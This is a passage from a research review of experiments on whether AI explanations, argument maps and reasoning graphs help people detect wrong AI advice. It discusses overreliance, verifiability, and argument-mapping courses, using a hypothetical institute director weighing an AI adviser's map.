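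Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, and researchers could test maps the same way. Some reviewers would see the adviser's real map. Others would see a placebic map with the same number of boxes and arrows, in which every supporting claim only restates the conclusion, such as "publication is the right choice" beneath "the institute should publish". A third group would read the placebic map's claims as a paragraph. If reviewers accepted the advice more often with the placebic map than with the paragraph, the reasons could not explain the difference, because neither version would give any.

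## When explanations lead people to accept wrong AI advice

Real reasons, like empty ones, can mislead people, because some evidence often supports a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, complains about the characters, and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI classifies the review as positive and highlights some of the praise to explain this. The highlighted words are in the review and are positive, so someone who looks only at them will accept the wrong answer.

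A language model writes its explanation to support whatever answer it has given. People who read the explanation see reasons for that answer and perhaps none for the others, whereas without it they would have to look for reasons themselves. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that a model can make an explanation more persuasive without being any more confident in the answer. A convincing explanation may therefore reveal little about whether the answer is right. Unless people check the explanation, it can make them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

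### When the AI is no better than its users

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, including blind trust, would have raised their scores.

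To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks and ended up with about 100 people in each condition. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation.

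The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences, based on a test preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so one of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style, and readers couldn't rely on clumsy writing to spot a wrong answer.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence figure, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, people did about 5 percent better with the explanation when the AI was wrong. Most people could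 spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, which may be why the explanations didn't mislead them.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. The AI was right in 73 percent of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, but made their decisions worse when it was wrong.

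Accepting AI advice more often can help when people are rejecting a lot of correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. When the researchers added explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data, the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. But people had only become more willing to follow the AI. They hadn't become better at telling its good advice from its bad, so the same change would have hurt them if the AI had been wrong more often.

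### The cost of checking

Perhaps people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an AI's account of a passage, for example, is hardly quicker than reading the passage. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

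A simple version of this trade-off is that checking is worthwhile when

p × s × L > k

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss that the person would then avoid, and k is the cost of the check. An explanation can encourage checking by lowering k or raising s. It can also discourage checking, by making people think that p is smaller than it is.

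Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested an exit, and for some people it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, where finding the exit alone was hard, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

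The researchers then gave other people the same path in words, as a list beginning "left, left, up, right". To check the list, people had to trace it through the maze by eye, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no path. In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

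People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five and checking always leads to the right exit, each check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, and that people can overcome it without cognitive forcing functions, the interface steps that Buçinca and colleagues used to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. But mazes suit the theory unusually well, because every wrong explanation in these experiments showed a line crossing a wall, which anyone can see. To find out that the film review's highlights are misleading, a person has to read the rest of the review.

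### Whether the answer can be verified

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match may take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed colouring quickly. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find. They argue that, for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer.

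Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, where they judged that it did not, the person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were out, so knowing which explanations had worked could have influenced their judgments.

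Checking an AI's explanation often doesn't settle whether its answer is right. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch.

Comparisons are harder to verify. Suppose an AI is asked which of a maze's three exits is nearest, and it names one and draws the path to it. A person can confirm that the path is open, but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. They did not test the prediction, but it matters for advice because most advice is a comparison. For example, "The institute should publish its evaluation method" means that publishing the method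 is better than keeping it secret, or than publishing the scoring rules but not the questions. The adviser's map shows the argument for only one of these options.

Fok and Weld also borrow a distinction from research on group decisions, between tasks with an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, such as maths problems, and tasks that call for judgment, where nobody can demonstrate the answer. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports an experiment on a judgment task, in which people screened entries to a competition for projects with social impact. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions when given without an explanation. When the AI added a written explanation, people followed the recommendations more but decided no better, and they were less likely to challenge wrong ones.

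### Sources and contradictions

Most factual answers are harder to check than a maze solution but easier to check than a judgment, because people can verify them if they have somewhere to look. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking GPT-4o why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

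The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answers. The last two columns apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to those figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
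| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The sensitivities are negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People may not have used the sources to check the answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and provided links, even people who clicked usually kept the wrong answer. They got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't click. Some participants wrote that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a model that attached irrelevant links might seem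 just as credible.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 percent of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28 percent of those who saw an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Even when the explanations contradicted themselves, people accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident, so the difference might partly reflect the three questions involved.

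*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, uses this experiment to distinguish features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative or complete. The same feature can do both. For example, a link lets readers check a claim, but it also reassures those who never open it.

### Puzzles and legal reasoning

The effect of explanations may also depend on the kind of problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In one, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the panel that completed a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after each step.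 Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The explanations therefore raised the students' confidence but not their measured accuracy, although a sample of 27 could easily miss a small gain.

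Another experiment gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. Some students who had help from an AI saw a written explanation, and others saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer. On the four puzzles that the AI got wrong, students who saw the explanation answered 16.2 percent correctly, compared with 37.5 percent for students who saw the probabilities.

An early version of the paper described a "Persuasion Paradox", but the November 2026 version supports a weaker claim. The differences in this kind of error recovery between the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). With 20 students in each group, the two percentages amount to about 13 and 30 puzzles out of 80. The comparison was also confounded, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, a specialised image model supplied the probabilities, and the researchers picked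 the puzzles separately for each group to get the right number of errors. Explanations may cause a harm of this size, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do.

On LSAT questions, explanations had the opposite effect. Eighty students took part, again with an AI that was wrong on four questions in ten. Those who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5 percent of its right answers and corrected 27.5 percent of its wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation by GPT-5 accepted 89.2 percent and corrected 47.5 percent. Overall accuracy was 72.5 percent with the explanation and 48.5 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. It is less certain that the improvement in correcting wrong answers was significant, because the paper gives the same test statistic for it as for overall accuracy, probably by mistake.

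Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations fit verbal problems better than visual ones, because people don't have to translate words into shapes. It may matter as much that the researchers asked GPT-5 to comment on all four possible answers to the LSAT questions, but asked Claude to explain only its chosen answer to the visual puzzles. Students taking the LSAT could therefore compare the comments and notice that another answer fitted better. This might also be why the LSAT explanations helped more than those in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, many of which argued for a single answer. We can't tell from these experiments, because they also used different models and problems.

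### What to expect from an argument map

An argument map makes some checks easier but not others. It shows which claims are meant to support which, so reviewers can quickly check whether a premise supports the claim above it. This should help most with wrong conclusions drawn from sound evidence, which were common in Graphionale's maps for wrong answers.

Putting a claim in an argument map doesn't by itself make it easier to tell whether the claim is false. In the maze experiments, the highlighted path lay on the maze itself, so people could see where it hit a wall. But if a box in an argument map claims that a drug worked in mice, a reader must still look up the study to check. A link from the box to the right page of the study would make that easier. A map should therefore reduce overreliance where people can easily check each claim against evidence. Where the claims only look checkable,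 a map could increase overreliance, because its tidy layout may lead reviewers to think that checking isn't worth the effort.

The institute's map is mostly of the second kind. The three premises beneath "publication will improve the method" are all forecasts, and the director can't look up any of them or the probabilities. There is nothing yet to compare with the 0.6 beside "the institute can fix the flaws in time", though it looks like a measurement. Reading the box takes a few seconds, so k is tiny, but s is close to zero because reading it would almost never reveal a wrong forecast.

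Better checks are possible, but they take more work. The institute could show its method to a few outsiders in confidence, count the flaws they find and time the repairs. Suppose the director thinks there is a 20 percent chance that publishing is a mistake, that the mistake would lose the institute 500 days of staff work, and that the trial would have a 50 percent chance of revealing it. The trial is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 = 50 days of work. These numbers are invented, but they show why a director might sensibly spend weeks testing one box on the map. The adviser could also attach records to the relevant boxes showing what happened when other institutes published their tests. This would take less work than a trial and make the forecasts easier to judge, though it couldn't verify them.

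Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the advice proved right, as most experiments do, because even a good forecast can turn out badly. They would ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. For the director, that depends partly on the adviser's record. If the adviser has given a probability of 0.6 to a hundred earlier claims and about 60 came true, the 0.6 on this map deserves some weight. If only 30 came true, the director should trust it much less, even if the map is carefully drawn.

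## Experiments that draw AI reasoning as a graph or a plan

If a map helps when people can check each claim, it should help with puzzles, where the reader has all the clues. The Graphionale experiment tested this for argument maps, and the result depended on the kind of puzzle. Several smaller experiments compared text with other diagrams, or plain reasoning with reasoning that follows a plan.

### The Graphionale experiment

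Wang and colleagues recruited 204 American adults online and randomly assigned them to verbal or visual puzzles, and to reasoning shown as a graph or as text from the same map. Each of the four groups had between 46 and 57 people. In one kind of verbal puzzle, people used a timetable of someone's other activities to work out when that person could have gone to the park. In harder ones, they put seven objects in order or tracked them through a series of swaps. In the visual puzzles, they chose the missing panel that completed the pattern in a grid of shapes.

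Each participant did five easy puzzles and ten hard ones. They answered each puzzle alone, read the AI's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. The AI argued for a wrong answer on one easy puzzle and four hard ones. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $4 for correct answers, with more at stake on two of the puzzles the AI got wrong, so they had some incentive to look for errors.

Besides over-trust and under-trust, the researchers measured error correction, the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one. The table shows how graph readers differed from text readers, in percentage points. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

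| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed (over-trust) | −14.4 | about +11, not significant |
| Right answers rejected (under-trust) | about +3, not significant | +18.6 |
| Wrong answers corrected | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Appropriate decisions overall | about +3, not significant | −16.5 |

### Verbal puzzles

On verbal puzzles, graph readers followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers than text readers did and corrected more of them. They rejected hardly any more of its right answers, so the graph had not just made them more suspicious overall. We would expect this pattern if maps expose errors by making each step checkable, and it is the best evidence against illusory rigor in these experiments.

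The benefit was modest, though. Each person saw five wrong answers, so a drop of 14 points means they followed about 0.7 fewer of them. The graph did not help people accept the other ten answers, which were right, so the overall share of appropriate decisions rose by only about three points.

The gains were larger on hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that a graph helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That may be true, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong answer, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit on easy puzzles.

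On the verbal puzzles, graph readers rated their satisfaction, the format's usability and how much they had learned 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on seven-point scales than text readers did. They also found the task more demanding, and some complained about too many branches. Thirteen of the 57 said their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI reasoned correctly. One reported no longer trusting the AI after finding a mistake, which counts in the graph's favor, since it is meant to expose mistakes.

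### Visual puzzles

On visual puzzles, the graph clearly made decisions worse. Wang and colleagues write that the risk of a graph giving flawed reasoning unwarranted credibility "was realized" here, which would be direct evidence of illusory rigor. But they don't report a significant rise in over-trust. The significant effects they report were that people rejected right answers more often, corrected wrong ones less often, and made fewer appropriate decisions overall.

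We can work out roughly how much over-trust rose. The researchers coded graph and text as +1 and −1, and did the same for verbal and visual puzzles. With that coding, the interaction coefficient b is a quarter of the difference between the graph's two effects:

(effect on verbal puzzles) − (effect on visual puzzles) = 4b

For over-trust, b is −6.4 points and the effect on verbal puzzles is −14.4, so the effect on visual puzzles is −14.4 + (4 × 6.4) = +11.2. The method can be checked against error correction, for which the paper gives all three numbers. The difference between 12.7 and −23.3 is 36.0, four times the coefficient of 9.0.

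Graph readers probably followed more wrong answers, but the estimate is imprecise. The significance level for verbal puzzles implies a margin of error of about 13 points, and the margin for visual puzzles should be similar because the groups were nearly as large. The true effect on visual puzzles could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 25 points.

The fall in error correction doesn't settle whether people overtrusted the AI either, because people who reject a wrong answer can still fail to find the right one. Of the 23 points of lost correction, about 11 came from people following the AI's wrong answer and about 12 from people choosing a different wrong answer. Only the first group could have found the flawed reasoning too credible.

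The under-trust result is the hardest to reconcile with the researchers' claim. Graph readers rejected almost two more of the ten right answers than text readers did. If the orderly graph had made reasoning look more credible in general, graph readers should have accepted more right answers too.

A simpler explanation is that people couldn't connect the graph with the picture. The program's prompt calls for labels such as "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87", and few people can match such numbers to shades of grey on a screen. Of the 120 maps that the researchers checked for right answers, ten contained claims about fine visual details that nobody could verify from the image. Participants asked for colours and highlights on the images themselves. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a diagram helps only if its structure matches that of the problem, the way an argument map matches a chain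 of deductions but not a picture.

The visual puzzles offer some support for the idea of false credibility. Graph readers spent less time on each puzzle (28.2 seconds compared with 36.7), yet rated the AI's reasoning as more helpful, engaging and satisfying. The researchers infer that people felt they understood the reasoning and so didn't check it. But people might also have spent less time because they gave up on the graph and kept their own answers, which would also explain the under-trust. Since everyone answered each puzzle before seeing the reasoning, the data could show how often people who rejected a right answer were keeping their first one. Without that analysis, the puzzles show that a badly matched map can harm decisions, but are weak evidence that it does so by making bad reasoning look good.

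### People who enjoy hard thinking

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person likes mental effort. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking people how much they agreed with four statements, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun".

When they split the verbal group in half by this score, graphs reduced over-trust by 19.5 points in the half who liked thinking more and made no reliable difference in the other half. They conclude that an argument map helps only people who are willing to work through it. This is plausible, since the reader still has to check the map.

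In their more sensitive analysis, which uses the whole range of scores and both kinds of puzzle, graphs cut over-trust by a further 14 points for each standard deviation of need for cognition, but also raised under-trust by a further 7. The AI gave twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the two changes cancel out, at about 0.7 of a puzzle each. The researchers found no significant link between need for cognition and the graph's effect on appropriate decisions overall. The graph seems to have made keen thinkers more critical of all the AI's answers, right and wrong. This extra criticism may still help a director whose adviser sometimes proposes something irreversible, because a wrongly rejected plan can usually be reconsidered later.

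### Arithmetic as a graph

A graph again did better than plain text in an experiment on arithmetic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, judged whether each was correct, and named the faulty step in any they judged wrong. In the graph, each node was a quantity and each edge an operation, such as multiplying the number of tiles by their size.

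| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than the average student with the graph. Scores in the first column therefore don't show whether students found errors or merely expected them. The second column is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a student who guessed which step was wrong would usually have missed. But with only one correct solution per student, the experiment provided very little evidence about false alarms.

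It is also doubtful that the graph itself caused the improvement. All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. All three also had a summary of the problem and a colour for each quantity, which the plain text lacked. Most of the improvement may therefore come from colours, summaries and buttons, which a designer could add to ordinary prose.

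### Six ways of writing out the same solution

The experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which the best-liked format produced many false alarms, tested whether more structure in text, without diagrams, helps people judge AI reasoning. Fifty people recruited in university classes read solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. Three were a direct answer, plain step-by-step text, and a step-by-step solution chosen by majority vote from five attempts. The other three were Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out; Least-to-Most, which breaks the problem into smaller questions; and Buffer of Thoughts, which fills in a template taken from earlier problems.

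The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a false premise. The table shows how many people liked each format best, how often they reported an error in a correct solution, and how often they found a planted error.

| Format | Liked best | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
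| Majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

A false alarm shows too much suspicion, so the high false-alarm rates for structured formats are, if anything, evidence against overtrust. Failing to locate a planted error could reflect overtrust, if people thought the solution was correct, but they could also have noticed something wrong and blamed the wrong step. The published percentages combine these two cases.

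The percentages come from small samples. Each person judged each format only once in this task, and the false alarm rates of 7.7 and 19.2 percent match 2 and 5 out of 26. A difference of three people could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, since 95.5 percent fits 21 out of 22 and 57.1 percent is probably 12 out of 21.

Even so, structure may not be the cause. The researchers used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail. People located errors in Least-to-Most, which is highly structured, almost as well as in plain text. But Least-to-Most also had a different mix of problems from most formats. It and Buffer of Thoughts were the only formats in which the researchers could plant errors on factual questions, while the other four had planted errors only in arithmetic and logic. The safest conclusion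 is that adding a plan to AI reasoning doesn't reliably help people check it.

### Reasoning that users can edit or explore

The tasks in *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) were more like deciding whether to publish a testing method than puzzles and arithmetic are. In the study, 16 people considered two everyday dilemmas with an AI's help. One was whether to step in when ageing parents are struggling with their finances but resent interference. Each person saw the model's reasoning on one dilemma as editable text, and on the other as a tree of topics that they could add to, prune or rewrite.

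On seven-point scales, people rated their awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning at 4.69 on average with the text and 6.25 with the tree. Their confidence in their own decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06. Their caution in reading the AI's final response rose from 3.56 to 4.31, but not significantly. Seven people became more cautious with the tree and seven became less cautious, one of whom said that time spent on the reasoning had made the final response easier to trust.

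This rise in confidence might be illusory rigor, or people might have made better decisions and known it. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so Pang and colleagues couldn't tell which. We also can't attribute the change to the tree's shape, because the tree version paused for questions about people's circumstances and the text version didn't. Participants rarely edited the tree unless prompted, and one said of the text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". The questions alone might make people think about assumptions, even without a tree.

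*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's raw reasoning text with two other layouts, a timeline and a set of nested boxes, in a test with 18 people. With the new layouts, people wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy and found the work easier, but they were no better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The questions were too easy to reveal a difference in either direction. The researchers also built a diagram with nodes and arrows but dropped it after trying it with four experts, because in long reasoning the crossing lines made it no easier to follow than the other layouts.

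Other developers have relied on users' opinions. *Vis-CoT* (2025) reports that trust in an AI rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5 when people could inspect and change its reasoning as a graph. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that marks likely errors on a diagram of the reasoning. Its evidence from users comes from interviews with 16 people who found the tool helpful. Neither result shows whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

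### Preference and performance

In Graphionale, users were more satisfied with text for verbal puzzles and with graphs for visual ones, but in both cases the other format helped more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people don't prefer the format that helps them most. However, each participant saw only one format, so none of them expressed a preference between the two.

The format preferences of participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment were less misguided than they first appear. Plan-and-Solve beat plain step-by-step text by only 13 votes to 11. Plain text got the most votes (16) for making errors easiest to detect, and it did have the best results. Least-to-Most got the most votes for showing where an error was, and it came second on that measure. Participants didn't notice how often Least-to-Most led them to see errors that weren't there, which isn't surprising, since nobody told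 them which of their reports were false alarms.

In the arithmetic experiment, the students who used the graph were both the most satisfied and the most accurate, although those who used interactive text were the most eager to study maths that way in future.

So people don't always like the worse format, but how much they like a format is a poor guide to how well it works. Checking a chain of deductions is tiring and finding a mistake in it is unsettling, so a map that works may be unpleasant to use. A map that breaks a confusing picture into neat statements can be pleasant to use even when the statements don't help.

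### From puzzles to strategic advice

Graphionale's good result comes from puzzles whose clues settle every claim, but the director's premises are forecasts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicting values that don't break down into separate steps. None of these experiments measured how often people accept bad strategic advice.

None of these experiments tested expert reviewers. The participants were online workers, students and other volunteers. Experts did try Felder and colleagues' early designs, but only to help choose among them. An expert on AI testing might get more from a map than a student solving a puzzle does, because the expert can compare each box with past cases. But experts might need the map less, because they can already follow the argument in prose.

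None of these experiments removed an important consideration from a map to see whether reviewers would notice. Some of Graphionale's maps for wrong answers left out a constraint, and Zhou and colleagues included solutions with a missing step, for which they found no significant difference between formats. But in both cases, a careful reader could find the gap from the question on the screen. If the director's map never mentioned developers training their models to pass the tests, the director would have to think of that danger without such help.

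## Making a map compared with being handed one

The best evidence that argument maps improve reasoning comes from university courses in which students learn to draw them. A reviewer who receives a finished map from an AI system only reads it, and may not get the same benefits.

### Courses in argument mapping

Van Gelder explains in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) that these courses are based on the idea that pictures help our brains cope with the complexity of reasoning. In the most common exercise, students read a short text and draw its argument. Even people trained in philosophy can find this surprisingly hard.

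*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a 12-week seminar that 105 first-year students at Princeton took between 2013 and 2017, in classes of 15. Each week the students mapped passages from philosophy papers, first in small groups and then as homework, and revised their maps after comments from instructors. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, recruited mainly from those who had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place.

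Both groups answered LSAT logical reasoning questions at the beginning and end of the term. These questions present short arguments in prose, and many ask for a flaw or a hidden assumption, so drawing good diagrams isn't enough to do well. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the comparison group answered 0.5 more. That is an effect size of 0.71, where 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large. But the seminar students started with somewhat lower scores, and students with low scores tended to gain more. After the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

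The seminar students also seemed to understand arguments better. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar marked 15 seminar essays and 44 from a lecture course with the same readings and topics. On a nine-point scale for understanding, the seminar essays averaged 7.5 and the lecture essays 5.8.

Other courses have had similar results. Van Gelder pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester mapping course, and found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gain was 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. For comparison, he cites estimated gains of 0.11 for a semester of college in general and 0.34 for critical thinking courses of all kinds.

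None of this shows that the diagrams caused the gains. Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. Seminar students also practiced for at least ten hours a week, with three instructors in the room and written comments on every student's work, while the comparison group had no training in argument analysis. The same amount of practice with prose might have worked as well, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from drawing the diagrams.

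The pooled figures are weaker evidence. Van Gelder, who helped develop mapping software, calls his analysis work in progress. Many of the 26 studies were unpublished, and nobody had run a large randomised trial. His comparison with ordinary courses also relies on separate studies, which may have used different tests. According to Cullen and colleagues, most of the earlier mapping studies used a low-quality critical thinking test. When researchers gave students both that test and LSAT questions, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large.

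Intensive mapping courses probably do improve reasoning, even if the practice matters more than the diagrams. The students answered the LSAT questions without maps in front of them, so their own skill had improved, which van Gelder suggests may come from learning mental templates for arguments. Taking such a course might make a director better at judging AI advice in any format, but receiving a map does not teach that skill.

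### Reading a finished map

A finished map could help people remember an argument, understand it, or judge whether it is good. Reviewers most need help with judging, but researchers have mainly tested memory and understanding.

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 students ten minutes to study either a text or a map of an argument about whether computers can think. The students who studied the map remembered more of the argument but didn't understand it any better.

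*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports further experiments by the same researchers. To test recall, they showed students a claim followed by "because" or "but" and asked for the missing reason or objection. To test comprehension, they asked whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main conclusion. The table shows average scores from two experiments, the first with 131 students and the second with 286.

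| Test | Text readers | Map readers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: recall, in a lecture hall (out of 28) | 5.80 | 7.97 |
| First experiment: recall, alone in a booth (out of 28) | 4.29 | 6.18 |
| First experiment: comprehension, in a lecture hall (out of 12) | 7.08 | 6.58 |
| First experiment: comprehension, alone in a booth (out of 12) | 7.44 | 6.54 |
| Second experiment: recall of a 30-claim argument (out of 24) | 7.76 | 10.83 |
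| The same, a week later | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| Second experiment: recall of a 50-claim argument (out of 24) | 5.26 | 6.47 |
| The same, a week later | 3.94 | 4.05 |

Map readers remembered more than text readers right after reading, but a week later the difference was no longer statistically significant. They did no better on comprehension, even though a map shows which claims are reasons and which are objections. Both groups scored close to 6 on comprehension, about what guessing would produce, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. The researchers also collected the maps before testing anyone, whereas a director can keep looking at the map while deciding, so these experiments may underestimate how much a map helps with understanding.

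In a third experiment, 136 students read a text about the right to bear arms. Some then filled in 12 blank boxes on a map of it, others filled in 12 blank lines in an indented outline, and the rest wrote a summary. On a recall test scored out of 24, the map group averaged 9.42, the outline group 7.76 and the summary group 4.84. The difference between the map and the outline was not significant, and Dwyer and colleagues suggest that arranging claims in a hierarchy helps most. If so, an AI adviser could provide much of a map's benefit with an indented list.

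None of these experiments had students judge whether the argument was good. A director who remembers every reason for publishing the evaluation method may still not know whether the reasons are strong enough. If the map is one-sided, remembering its claims better might do some harm, because familiar claims can seem truer. The best evidence that a finished map can improve judgment is still the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which maps helped people reject wrong answers to verbal puzzles.

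### Scoring evidence in a grid

Intelligence analysts have their own technique for laying out reasoning, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. ACH starts from several rival hypotheses, rather than from one conclusion as an argument map usually does.

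The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Each cell gets a score from −2, if the evidence is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis, to 2, if it is highly consistent. The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, then adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

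Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) show in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that this rule can give strange results. Suppose one hypothesis scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second counts as more likely, because the rule ignores the evidence in favour of the first.

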